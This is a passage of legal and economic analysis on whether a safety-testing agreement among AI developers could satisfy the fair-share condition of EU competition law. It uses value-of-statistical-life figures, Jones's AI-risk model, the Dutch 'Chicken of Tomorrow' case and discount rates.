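Even when a collective benefit counts, the developers have to show that users gain at least as much as they lose. The expected benefit of safety agreements is mostly a lower risk, so the developers need a way to value that reduction in euros.

### The compensation formula

For the average user, the condition is:

r × V + q ≥ L

Here r is how much the agreement lowers the user's risk of dying in a given year, V is the value of a statistical life, q is the yearly gain from better products, and L is the yearly loss from higher prices, delay and weaker competition. Averages are enough because full compensation applies to users as a group.

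Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, so it is not the price of a person. If each of 100,000 people would pay 40 euros to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay 4 million euros to prevent one expected death, which makes the value of a statistical life 4 million euros. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023), a manual for assessing new EU policies, defines it in the same way and compares it to choosing between safety equipment at different prices.

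The 2023 Guidelines do not prescribe this method for competition cases, but it fits the rule of full compensation. A user who would pay 40 euros for a protection and loses 30 euros to get it is better off.

The formula covers only deaths. Its left side should also include the illness, theft and power cuts that the agreement prevents, valued at what they would have cost users. This matters for business customers, because the risk of death applies only to people. If a court examined businesses as a separate category of users, the developers would have to compensate them through better products and less damage to their systems.

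### The break-even point

If a statistical life is valued at 4 million euros and each user loses 30 euros with no improvement in the products, the agreement must lower each user's yearly risk of death by 7.5 in a million (30 divided by 4 million) to offset the loss. For comparison, an EU resident's yearly risk of dying in a road accident is about 45 in a million.

Reducing the annual risk of death by 7.5 in a million across 150 million users prevents 1,125 expected deaths a year. That is worth 4.5 billion euros, exactly what users lose. If the same reduction applies to all 450 million residents, it prevents 3,375 expected deaths and is worth 13.5 billion euros. Users receive only a third of that benefit, so the agreement only just passes even though its total benefit is three times their loss.

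If everyone's gain counted, a risk reduction of 2.5 in a million would be enough. It would be worth 10 euros to each resident, or 4.5 billion euros in total. Ignoring non-users therefore triples the required reduction.

The reduction in risk that each user needs does not depend on the number of non-users. With 3 billion non-users instead of 300 million, the agreement would still have to lower each user's risk by 7.5 in a million, although the test would leave out a much larger benefit. The number of users does affect how the user test compares with one that counts everyone's gain. If 300 million residents used AI and each lost 30 euros, the total loss would be 9 billion euros, and a reduction of 5 in a million would be enough if everyone's gain counted. The user test would still require 7.5 in a million, only one and a half times as much.

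### Official values

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes values for assessing restrictions on hazardous substances. Its *Reference willingness-to-pay values for monetising chemicals health impacts* (2023) gives a lower value of 4.7 million euros and a higher value of 6.6 million euros for preventing a premature death, in 2024 prices. The figures come from a 2014 online survey of about 3,400 people in the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK, most of them aged 45 to 60. Respondents said what they would pay for a lower risk of cancer or a better chance of surviving it.

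The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a higher figure for the EU, 8.4 million US dollars in 2022, or about 8 million euros at that year's exchange rate. Adjusting for lower prices in the EU than in the US would reduce the euro figure. The Commission's 2023 toolbox still gives the OECD's previous figure of 3.6 million in 2005 dollars, which inflation and income growth would raise to 5.1 million by 2022. The rest of the increase to 8.4 million reflects newer studies, better statistical methods and the use of an average instead of a median.

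| Value of a statistical life | Required reduction for users (per million) | Required if everyone's gain counts (per million) | EU deaths prevented a year when users break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 4 million euros | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3,375 |
| ECHA, lower: 4.7 million | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2,870 |
| ECHA, higher: 6.6 million | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2,050 |
| OECD: about 8 million | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1,690 |

The last column follows the European Commission's advice to show lives saved alongside their monetary value. The Commission also warns policymakers to use such values mainly to illustrate the scale of a problem, not as the principal basis for a decision. A competition authority might be equally reluctant to decide a case on this calculation alone.

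Developers would do best to start from ECHA's lower value, because it is official and cautious. ECHA lets applicants use other values if they justify them and also test their results with the reference values. The same practice would be sensible in a competition case. It is unclear whether people value protection from a catastrophe and protection from cancer equally. They might pay more to avoid a catastrophe because it would also kill their families, or less because it seems remote. The OECD recommends against adjusting its figures for the type of risk or for age, because the evidence is not strong enough.

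At 4.7 million euros, users need a reduction of 6.4 in a million. If better products are also worth 5 euros a year to each user, the agreement has to make up only 25 euros, and the required reduction falls to 5.3 in a million.

Suppose, as before, that the joint test lowers the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Users break even if the pandemic would kill about 6.4% of them. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.3% of people (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that death rate, the test would be worth only 1.41 euros a year to each user. Avoiding economic damage would add about 16 cents, because a loss of 4% of GDP is about 1,600 euros per EU resident and the test lowers the chance of that loss by 1 in 10,000. The developers' case therefore depends on catastrophes much deadlier than Covid-19.

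### How much Jones would spend on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimated how much society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. There is a one-time risk of extinction after ten years. Spending on safety before then reduces the risk, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The person should spend on safety until another dollar would be worth as much spent on consumption as on increasing the chance of survival.

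In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The remaining life of an average American is valued at $10 million, or about 180 times what a person consumes in a year. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

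The result depends on the assumptions. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is valued at 5 million dollars, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little.

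The baseline gives no weight to future generations. In it, the value that people now alive place on their own survival justifies all of the spending, which makes the estimate unusually relevant to the fair-share condition. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure. They find that a social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk were as low as the most optimistic experts believe. This figure is harder to apply to today's users because the planner gives up consumption forever and removes the whole risk, whereas a joint test would remove only part of it.

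Jones's baseline risk of 1% over ten years is about 1,000 in a million a year if spread evenly. The developers' agreement must lower users' annual risk by 6.4 in a million, so removing 0.64% of the baseline risk would be enough. If the risk over the decade were 0.1%, the agreement would have to remove 6.4% of it. At 0.01%, it would have to remove 64%, and it is hard to believe that a single safety test could do that.

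The size of the risk therefore matters much more than the choice between ECHA's and the OECD's values, and it also has the weakest evidence. Jones assumed a risk of 1% rather than estimating it. The paper mentions a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These opinions about an event that has never happened would help to show that the risk deserves attention, but would not prove its size to a sceptical court.

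The model also differs from the agreement in that everyone contributes and all the money goes towards lowering the risk. Under the agreement, only users pay, and the developers can spend the extra revenue from higher prices on anything they like. Jones's work supports the claim that people should value a lower risk highly, but the developers would still need separate evidence that their test lowers it.

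### What delay costs users

The loss of 30 euros might consist of 10 euros from higher prices and 20 euros from delay. Users would lose 20 euros from delay if two new models a year each arrived a month late and each was worth 10 euros a month more to the user than the model it replaced. Users would keep the older model while they waited, so they would lose only the difference.

The 10 euros that users lose count under the fair-share condition, which protects users and not developers. An economist assessing the effect on society as a whole would leave them out, because the developers gain the same amount. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025) explains that such transfers normally cancel out at that level. The Commission also lists reduced competition and reduced innovation among the indirect costs of regulation, and assigns them to consumers and businesses rather than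 to citizens in general. An agreement between rivals can impose the same costs, and the developers would have to include them in L.

The 20 euros for delay could be much too low if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Suppose a user earns 20,000 euros a year and the agreement keeps them permanently one month behind. If AI raises that income by 1% a year, the user loses one-twelfth of 1%, or about 17 euros a year, which is close to the assumed 20 euros. If AI raises it by 10% a year, the loss is 167 euros. With the 10 euros in higher prices, users would then lose 177 euros a year and would need a risk reduction of 38 in a million to break even.

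Medical progress could matter even more, because lives have such a high value in the formula. About 1% of EU residents die each year, or 10,000 in a million. Suppose AI lowers that death rate by 1% a year, and the agreement again keeps users a month behind. Their yearly risk of death is about 8.3 in a million higher than without the agreement, a loss worth 39 euros to each of them. The developers would have to offset this loss as well as the original 30 euros, so the test would need to lower users' risk by 14.7 in a million.

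The developers could reply that most users are younger than the average resident. If their yearly death rate were 3 in 1,000, the delay would raise their risk by only 2.5 in a million, and the required reduction would be 8.9. A month's delay to an AI model also need not delay a new medicine by a month, because clinical trials take years and researchers can begin with the older model. But if the developers count lives that their test saves outside the AI market, they cannot reasonably leave out lives lost there because of the delay.

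Jones (2025) shows in a later presentation why medical gains change the answer so much. Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If it loses value slowly, people should accept a risk of 33%. Under more cautious assumptions, the limit is 2% or less, because a person who already lives well gains little from another television and a great deal from more years of life. But if AI also halves the death rate, people should accept a risk of about 25% even under the cautious assumptions.

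Delay could also leave people exposed to danger for longer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes earlier research in which faster technological progress reduces existential risk, or at least does not increase it, because it brings safety sooner. A delayed model might have found security flaws before criminals did, or helped to design a vaccine. The developers should therefore subtract any risk that the delay creates from the risk that the test removes. If the result is zero or less, the safety benefit cannot justify the agreement, whatever the value of a statistical life.

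The table shows the reduction users need under different assumptions, with a value of 4.7 million euros and a delay of one month. The last column compares this reduction with Jones's baseline risk.

| Assumption | Required reduction (per million a year) | Share of a 1% ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 30 euros | 6.4 | 0.6% |
| Loss of 30 euros, products improve by 5 euros | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| Loss of 100 euros | 21.3 | 2.1% |
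| AI raises incomes by 10% a year | 38 | 3.8% |
| AI lowers the average death rate by 1% a year | 14.7 | 1.5% |
| The same, but users have a lower death rate | 8.9 | 0.9% |

If the risk is near 1%, an agreement that removes 4% of it passes in every row. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, 10 in a million a year, an agreement fails in three of the six rows even if it removes all of it. People who disagree about AI risk will therefore disagree about whether users gain, even if they accept the same law and the same value of a statistical life.

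Users' age can also affect how much they benefit. If a virus mainly threatens older people, the joint test might lower the average resident's risk by 7 in a million but the average user's by only 4. The protection would be worth about 33 euros to the average resident and 19 euros to the average user, so the agreement would fail.

### When the harm falls on a small group

The formula is hardest to satisfy when an agreement saves many lives in a group that includes few users. Suppose criminals use AI to tamper with the systems that dispense medicine in care homes, killing 1,500 residents a year, and the agreement prevents all these deaths. Few people their age use AI, so assume that 150 of those saved are users.

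At 4.7 million euros per death prevented, the agreement is worth about 7 billion euros a year, well above the 4.5 billion that users lose. But users receive only 705 million of that, or 4.70 euros each. They are 25.30 euros a year worse off on average, so the agreement fails. It would probably fail the overlap requirement first, since almost no users live in care homes.

Describing the beneficiaries as everyone at risk would not help, because users' total benefit would stay the same. Even if a third of the people saved were users, the benefit would be only 15.67 euros per user. The agreement would have to save about 957 users a year to compensate users as a group.

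If a narrower safeguard blocked only requests that help someone attack medical equipment, and cost each user 3 euros a year instead of 30, the benefit of 4.70 euros would cover the loss, provided that a court counted that benefit. If the developers need the broader restriction, other benefits must make up the remaining 25.30 euros. Better products and protection against other dangers that users face themselves could supply part of it. The rest would have to come from what users would willingly pay to keep care-home residents safe.

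## What users would pay to protect other people

In the care-home example, the agreement saves 1,500 residents a year but leaves each user 25.30 euros worse off. It could still meet the fair-share condition if users care enough about the residents. The value users place on protecting the residents is an individual non-use value benefit, measured by their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay for that protection.

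To close the gap, the 150 million users would together have to be willing to pay about 3.8 billion euros a year to save the 1,350 residents who do not use AI. That is 2.8 million euros per resident, or 60% of the 4.7 million assumed for preventing a user's own death. Users with a parent in a care home might pay more than an equal share of this total, but many others would pay little or nothing.

### The Commission's rules on evidence

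The European Commission reasons in paragraphs 575 to 581 of its 2023 Guidelines that a customer who pays more for a product because it does less harm to others may see it as a better product. In economic terms, this is no different from paying more because the product works better. The people who benefit can be outside the relevant market and can include future generations.

Companies can measure this benefit with customer surveys, but the Commission warns that people may say they would pay more or less than they really would. Surveys should therefore give proper context, and their questions should account for social norms, customers' knowledge and habits, and how customers expect other people to behave.

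The parties must prove what their customers prefer and should not assume that customers share the parties' preferences. AI developers could easily make that mistake, for example by treating laboratory employees' signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement as evidence of what subscribers would pay for slower AI development.

Only the overall effect on users matters, as in *Asnef-Equifax*. If 30 million users would each pay 130 euros to protect care-home residents and the other 120 million would pay nothing, the average across all users is 26 euros. That covers the shortfall of 25.30 euros, although four in five users end up worse off.

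Evidence that users would pay for safer AI creates a problem under the indispensability condition, because one developer could sell it to them without an agreement. The European Commission says that agreements are generally not indispensable where there is demand for sustainable products, but accepts that one may be needed if the first company to act would be at a disadvantage. In a master's thesis on the Commission's 2022 draft guidelines, *Sustainability Benefits and Their Pass-on to Consumers under Article 101(3) TFEU*, Pälsi (2023) called this whole category of benefits faulty and proposed deleting it. That goes too far for AI safety, because a user may be willing to pay if everyone else does but see no point in paying alone.

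### The Chicken of Tomorrow

The Dutch authority measured willingness to pay when it assessed the "Chicken of Tomorrow" agreement. In February 2013, poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed that supermarkets would replace all ordinary chicken with the Chicken of Tomorrow by 2020. The chickens would be a slower-growing breed and live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21, more straw and six hours of unbroken darkness. Farmers would use fewer antibiotics and emit less ammonia and fine dust. Supermarkets could still sell chicken that met higher standards.

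The participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought. The ACM found that the agreement restricted competition because shoppers there could no longer choose the cheaper product. It then examined whether the benefits made up for this.

Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014), in *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’*, surveyed 1,603 people from an online household panel. Respondents first read about the living conditions of different kinds of chicken. Each then answered 15 questions that offered two kinds of chicken, or the option of buying neither. The products differed in seven ways:

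- how long the bird lived;
- whether it could go outdoors;
- how much space it had;
- whether it was certain to be fully stunned before slaughter;
- whether many or few other people bought the same kind;
- whether the market, an industry agreement or the government looked after welfare;
- the price, from 4 to 12 euros for 500 grams.

The researchers preferred this method to asking people directly what they would pay, because choosing between products is closer to real shopping. People also tend to overstate what they would pay when no real money is involved, so every question reminded respondents to think of their own budget.

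A statistical model then estimated how strongly each feature, and the price, affected people's choices. Dividing one effect by the other turns a feature into money:

willingness to pay for a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one euro on the price

For outdoor access, the two effects were 0.625 and 0.284, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.20 euros per 500 grams. Certain stunning was worth 3.17 euros. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered neither, but it did offer five more days of life, worth 2.3 cents each, and two fewer birds per square metre, worth 11.2 cents each. These came to 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents per kilogram of fillet.

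The environmental benefits added 14 cents. Mulder and colleagues based this figure on standard prices for pollution, which reflect the damage it causes or the cost of preventing it, rather than on the survey. They credited the whole amount to consumers. Lower antibiotic use added nothing, because farmers had already cut their use below the agreement's target. The total benefit was therefore 82 cents per kilogram, against an extra cost of 1.46 euros.

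The result did not depend on the choice of method. The table shows euros per kilogram of fillet.

| Method | Animal welfare | All benefits | Benefits minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice experiment | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| Choice experiment without the option of buying neither | 0.92 | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| Direct question, all answers | 0.25 | 0.39 | −1.07 |
| Direct question, answers of zero left out | 0.77 | 0.91 | −0.55 |

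Since consumers gained nothing on balance, the ACM concluded that the agreement failed both the efficiency and fair-share conditions. It also doubted that the agreement was indispensable, because supermarkets were already competing on animal welfare. According to the ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, its chairman, Chris Fonteijn, thought better information for shoppers could still achieve a great deal.

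### How reliable the chicken figures are

Van Horne, the economist who had calculated the cost of 1.46 euros, criticised how the ACM used it (Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*). The figure was the extra cost to supermarkets, which would not necessarily pass all of it on to shoppers. It also assigned the entire cost to fillet, although some could be assigned to other parts of the bird. This could have changed the result, because with benefits of 82 cents, consumers would have gained if supermarkets had passed on less than 56% of the cost. AI developers should likewise estimate what users will pay, which may differ from what the safety test costs. If an agreement weakens competition, prices could rise by more than that cost.

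Van Horne also argued that consumers knew too little to judge the welfare improvements, and that experts at Wageningen University rated them much higher. But the Wageningen experts whom Mulder and colleagues consulted expected at most a slight improvement, so the low value may have been about right.

The survey also implied that people would pay 11.99 euros more per kilogram for chicken with one star from the Better Life label, run by the Dutch animal protection society, than for ordinary chicken. In 2014, one-star fillet actually cost about 2.60 euros more, according to the ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020). At that price most shoppers should have bought it, but only 11% of the fresh chicken sold in supermarkets was organic or had any Better Life star.

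The ACM's explanation was that shoppers did not know enough about the label. Respondents may also have overstated what they would pay, or seen little point in paying when most other people did not. If they overstated, the survey's figures are too high, but under the other two explanations sales figures are a poor guide to what people value. Mulder and colleagues assumed that any exaggeration would affect all kinds of chicken equally and so cancel out in comparisons. The one-star result casts doubt on this assumption, because exaggeration that grows with the size of the improvement would not cancel out.

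The ACM's 2020 review found that almost all fresh supermarket chicken met or exceeded the planned standard without an agreement. An opponent of the AI developers could cite this as evidence that competition can raise standards on its own. The ACM was cautious about drawing that conclusion because it could not tell what would have happened if it had approved the agreement, and supermarkets may have kept to the spirit of the plan anyway.

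An economist writing in Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* raised a broader objection. Dutch consumers knew a good deal about chicken welfare, but companies may need to cooperate on problems that few customers have heard of. Competition law would then allow well-publicised projects and forbid little-known ones that are equally worthwhile. An agreement to protect medicine dispensers in care homes could easily fail for this reason.

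### Reflective willingness to pay

Roman Inderst and Stefan Thomas have proposed measuring what they call reflective willingness to pay to deal with low awareness. A survey would tell respondents about the consequences of their purchases and give them a chance to think before they answer. It could also tell them that, under the agreement, many more people will buy the sustainable product. The amounts respondents give may be higher than their purchases suggest.

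Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022), in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, developed the point about other buyers by reanalysing the ACM's data. They expected people to think less of an ordinary product once most others had stopped buying it. These are the values their estimates imply for 500 grams of chicken, in euros:

| Product | Few others buy it | Many others buy it |
|---|---|---|
| No welfare improvements | 4.20 | 6.16 |
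| Outdoor access only | 6.87 | 7.98 |

A supermarket that introduced outdoor chicken on its own could charge only 71 cents more for it than for ordinary chicken (€6.87 minus €6.16), because most people would still be buying the ordinary kind. If nearly everyone switched to outdoor chicken, the premium would be €3.78 (€7.98 minus €4.20). Inderst and colleagues argue that an authority should use the second figure when an agreement would change what most people buy. The gap between the two figures also helps explain why no supermarket wants to be the first to introduce outdoor chicken.

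But the second figure seems too high for the fair-share condition, because most of the increase comes from people valuing ordinary chicken less, which does not make anyone better off. Full compensation depends on how consumers fare with the agreement compared with how they would fare without it. Without it, most people buy ordinary chicken and value it at 6.16 euros. With it, most people buy outdoor chicken and value it at 7.98 euros. The gain is 1.82 euros, less than half of 3.78. The ACM made the same kind of comparison in 2014, when it assumed that many people would buy ordinary chicken without the agreement and the new chicken with it.

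Another objection is that the method can produce several amounts for the same person, depending on the information they get in the survey. Inderst and colleagues accept this and regard the amounts as equally true. They suggest that an authority may prefer the amount that gives more weight to sustainability, because sustainability is a goal of the EU Treaties. In their view, consumers still decide the outcome, since sustainability counts only as far as consumers would pay for it.

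That answer is only partly convincing. If a user would pay 20 euros before reading about a risk and 40 euros afterwards, and the agreement costs them 30, the outcome depends on which amount the authority uses. The Commission's insistence on actual preferences does not rule out informing people first, but it does not favour the higher amount. The Treaties also provide less support for using the higher amount for AI safety than for the environment.

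Informing respondents is also harder when the subject is AI. Researchers can tell them how much space a chicken has, but cannot state the risk of an AI catastrophe with similar confidence. Respondents who read that the risk is 1% over ten years would probably pay more than those who read 0.01%, so developers would have an interest in presenting the higher number. They would do better to let an independent institute write the information and test several levels of risk.

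### What a survey about AI would have to ask

About half of Dutch people said they would pay a little more for more sustainable chicken (Motivaction's *Factsheet Publieksonderzoek Kip van morgen*). This did little to help the supermarkets, because the amount people would pay was well below the cost. A poll in which most people want slower AI development would have the same weakness. Suppose 70% of users support an agreement and would pay 20 euros each for it, while the rest would pay nothing. The average is 14 euros, less than the gap of 25.30 euros. If only 30% support it but would pay 90 euros each, the average is 27 euros and the agreement passes.

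Polls may greatly overstate what users would give up for slower AI. Respondents give up nothing by expressing support. They may assume that the companies will bear the cost, or may not realise that they would wait longer for a product they use every day. Some will give the answer that sounds responsible. Many are not users, so their answers cannot show what users would pay.

Purchases, by contrast, can understate what users would pay for safety because of free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose every user would pay 30 euros a year for safer AI if all 150 million users paid. A user who pays alone loses 30 euros and is hardly any safer, so even a very worried user may choose the cheaper assistant.

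The chicken survey contains some evidence of this. Respondents would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams if many other people bought the same chicken. Mulder and Zomer (2017), in *Dutch Consumers’ Willingness to Pay for Broiler Welfare*, took this as a sign that people saw animal welfare as a public good, worth paying for only if others pay too. Social norms or a belief that popular products are better could also explain it. The effect may well be stronger for AI, because subscribing to a safer assistant does not stop a criminal from using another one, whereas a person who is alone in buying better chicken still supports better conditions for a few birds.

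Survey respondents should therefore be told that the agreement covers all four developers and that every user will bear the cost. An opponent might object that the Commission attributes non-use value benefits to voluntary choices by individual customers, and that paying only if everyone else must pay differs from such a choice. The developers could answer that the Commission wants surveys to take into account what people expect others to do.

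A suitable choice experiment would ask users to choose between subscriptions that differ in price, waiting time for new models and effects on care-home residents. Half the respondents could read that the safeguard saves 150 residents a year, and the other half that it saves 1,500. If both groups would pay the same, their answers probably show approval of a good cause rather than how much they value the lives saved. The sample should also resemble the developers' users. The chicken survey had too many people aged 40 to 80, and the same imbalance would matter more for AI because younger people use it much more than older people do.

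### Counting the same concern twice

Developers who rely on both collective and non-use value benefits could easily count the same protection twice. Suppose the agreement lowers each user's yearly risk of death by 3.2 in a million, which is worth about 15 euros at 4.7 million euros per death prevented. In a survey, users say they would pay an average of 25 euros a year for the agreement. If the developers add the two figures, they get 40 euros, more than the loss of 30. But the 25 euros presumably already includes the 15 for users' own safety, which leaves 10 for other people. The correct total is then 25 euros, and the agreement fails because this is less than the loss.

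Mulder and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by leaving the health gains from cleaner air out of their calculation of health benefits, because the prices they used for pollution already covered those gains.

Even the remaining 10 euros may include double counting. "Other people" includes other users, whose safety the developers have already counted in the collective benefit. A survey could avoid this by describing a safeguard that protects only people who do not use AI.

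Developers also need to be careful when counting what business customers would pay. A company might pay to protect care-home residents because its own customers want it to, or because it fears for its reputation. If those customers also use the AI indirectly and the developers have already counted what they would pay, adding the company's payment could count the same concern twice.

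## Safety benefits for future people

If users would pay to protect future generations, the developers can count that amount as an individual non-use value benefit. It is less clear whether they can also count what future people gain. A safety agreement could help people many years from now because some mistakes with AI are permanent, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download. A test that stops the release in 2027 may therefore prevent attacks in 2040 or 2080.

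Three groups could gain in those later years:

- today's users, later in their lives;
- future users, who do not buy AI products now but will one day;
- people who will never buy AI products, or who will be born so far in the future that nobody can say whether they will.

In footnote 409 of its 2023 Guidelines, the European Commission allows companies to count future benefits "to the extent that they will accrue to consumers in the relevant market". Today's users meet this condition most easily. A subscriber who is 25 now and will be safer at 45 because of the agreement also bears the harm it causes. The wording leaves some doubt about a subscriber who cancels at 40, but that person bore the harm too, so the benefit should still count.

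Under Article 101(3), an eight-year-old who will subscribe to an AI product in 2036 counts as a consumer only if the term includes people who join the market later. People who never buy AI products do not count as consumers, however much they benefit.

### Particular people or a changing group

The consumers who must receive a fair share can be read narrowly as the individuals who bear the harm, or more broadly as whoever buys the product at any given time. Inderst and Thomas (2020) defend the broader reading in *Prospective Welfare Analysis*, pointing out that the people in a market change constantly. Soon after an authority clears an agreement, one customer will have died and another will have become old enough to buy. An authority that forecasts next year's prices is already forecasting them for a slightly different set of people.

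They give the example of a research agreement that raises prices at once and improves the product some years later. People who buy only in the early years pay more and get nothing for it, yet the agreement can qualify because consumers gain over the whole period. The Commission's tyre example supports this reading, because it sets early buyers' gains against later buyers' losses without requiring them to be the same drivers.

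Inderst and Thomas focus mainly on irreversible harm. In their main example, fishing companies agree to use methods that protect endangered species, which raises the price of fish. Today's customers would not pay enough extra to cover the increase, but later customers, who know more about the damage, might. If an authority blocks the agreement and waits for preferences to change, the species may be extinct by then. AI developers could make a similar argument about models that cannot be withdrawn once they are public.

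Inderst and Thomas propose counting what future customers would pay for a product's features, but not the direct harm that present consumption does to those customers. Under their method, a lower risk of dying in a pandemic in 2045 would count only if customers at that time would pay more for AI products because of it. To count the lower risk itself, the developers would have to combine the broader reading of "consumers" with the Commission's rule on collective benefits.

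Inderst and Thomas also assume that a market usually stays the same over time. That is reasonable for the market for fish, but people have bought AI assistants for only a few years, and nobody knows whether a market for them will exist in 2076. Merger authorities rarely look more than four years ahead, because forecasts quickly become unreliable. Inderst and Thomas think that how much further an authority could look would depend on the quality of the forecast.

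A court would probably count new customers as consumers if the benefit arrives within a few years, since any price forecast already includes them. If the benefit is several decades away, the developers would struggle to prove who the customers will be or what they will buy.

### Why later benefits must be larger

Much of the benefit of AI safety is immediate, because users are safer as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls. When protection arrives later, it must be worth more, for two reasons the European Commission gives in its 2004 Guidelines. Consumers may go on losing money while they wait (paragraph 87), and a euro gained in the future is worth less than a euro lost today (paragraph 88).

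Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today:

value today = future benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. At 3%, a benefit of 1,000 euros in 50 years is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.03^50, or about 228 euros today.

Suppose the developers' agreement lasts ten years and costs each user 30 euros at the end of each year. At a 3% discount rate, those losses are worth 256 euros today. If the only benefit were a single gain of 1,000 euros per user in year 50, the agreement would fail, because that gain is worth only 228 euros today. The table shows how large the gain would have to be.

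| When the gain arrives | Gain needed per user (euros) |
|---|---|
| After 10 years | 344 |
| After 20 years | 462 |
| After 50 years | 1,122 |
| After 100 years | 4,918 |

These figures assume a constant number of users. On the narrow reading of "consumers", deaths make the test harder to pass. If 60% of today's users are still alive in 50 years, a gain of 1,000 euros to each survivor has a present value of only 137 euros for each of today's users. On the broader reading, new users replace those who have died, and the value stays at 228 euros. If the number of users also doubled, the value would be 456 euros for each of today's users, and the agreement would pass.

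### Which discount rate to use

According to the European Commission, the discount rate must reflect inflation, if any, and lost interest. This makes sense when the same person pays now and benefits later. A user who keeps 228 euros and earns 3% a year has 1,000 euros after 50 years, so a promise of 1,000 euros then is worth no more than 228 euros now.

Developers need to treat inflation consistently. If savings earn 5% a year and inflation is 2%, their purchasing power grows by about 3% a year. A benefit expressed in today's prices should therefore be discounted at 3%. Using 5% would count inflation twice and reduce the value of the 1,000 euros to 87 euros.

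Lost interest is a less convincing basis when today's users pay and other people benefit, because the interest would not go to the people who benefit. Governments use a social discount rate for such decisions. Economics alone cannot settle that rate, as the Center on Global Energy Policy (2023) explains, because it depends on ethical judgments such as how much value to place on future generations. A common formula is:

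social discount rate = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. The variable g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If g is 1.5% and η is 2, the rate is 3% even when δ is zero. A 3% rate can therefore reflect an expectation that future people will be richer, without implying that they matter less.

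The Commission generally uses a social discount rate of 3% after inflation in its own policy appraisals. Until 2021 it used 4%. Altiorem's *Which discount rate for sustainability?* summarises a proposal for 2.2%, which includes almost no discount for time itself and 0.2 percentage points for the yearly risk of catastrophe, including from AI. The table applies these rates and a rate of 1% to the ten-year agreement.

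| Rate | Value today of 1,000 euros in 50 years | Value today of the user's losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 608 | 284 | Passes |
| 2.2% | 337 | 267 | Passes |
| 3% | 228 | 256 | Fails |
| 4% | 141 | 243 | Fails |

The allowance for catastrophe lowers the value of future benefits because people may not survive to enjoy them, but an AI safety agreement would make their survival more likely. If an agreement permanently halved the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, the discount rate would fall to 2.1%, and 1,000 euros in 50 years would be worth 354 euros instead of 337. The developers could count this improvement through the discount rate or as a separate benefit, but not both.

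Uncertainty about the discount rate also raises the present value of distant benefits. If 1% and 5% are equally plausible, 1,000 euros in 50 years is worth either 608 or 87 euros today, which averages 348. A single rate of 2.1% gives the same result, which is below the 3% midpoint of the two rates. Over 100 years, the equivalent rate is only 1.7%. *Technical Report on Sustainability and Competition* (Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas, 2021), commissioned by the Dutch and Greek competition authorities, covers such declining rates among other tools.

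Policy appraisal also looks further ahead than merger control. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) advises officials to use methods that cover the whole period in which a measure has significant effects. In competition law, by contrast, time is "arguably a blind spot", according to a column in Competition Policy International (2022).

In its 2023 Guidelines, the European Commission requires only that future benefits be "appropriately discounted", but it refers back to the 2004 Guidelines for the method. Developers should therefore start with a market interest rate and use a social discount rate as a check. If the agreement passes only at the lower social rate, they would have to persuade a court to depart from the Commission's method.

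Even if a court counted benefits to distant generations, the discount rate would also determine how much they could add. If an agreement gave consumers the same benefit every year forever, the benefits after the first 50 years would make up 23% of the total present value at a 3% rate and 61% at a 1% rate.

### Arguments from the Treaties and the German climate order

The case for giving future people weight of their own begins with Article 3(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which commits the EU to sustainable development and to "solidarity between generations". Article 11 TFEU, on environmental protection, also has sustainable development as its stated aim, and Article 37 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is similar.

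In *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, a submission written with the environmental law group ClientEarth, Holmes (2022) relied on these three articles and invited the Commission to include costs and benefits to future generations. One example was deforestation outside the EU, which may do little direct harm to European consumers today but will affect them more as species and forests disappear.

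The Commission's sustainability chapter cites a 2012 United Nations resolution, which the ACM quotes as seeking a sustainable future "for our planet and for present and future generations". The resolution and the Treaty articles help to show that protecting future people is a legitimate objective, but not that gains to future people can compensate today's customers. The Treaty reference to "solidarity between generations" fits AI safety better than the environmental provisions do, but it is too general to change who must receive a fair share under Article 101(3).

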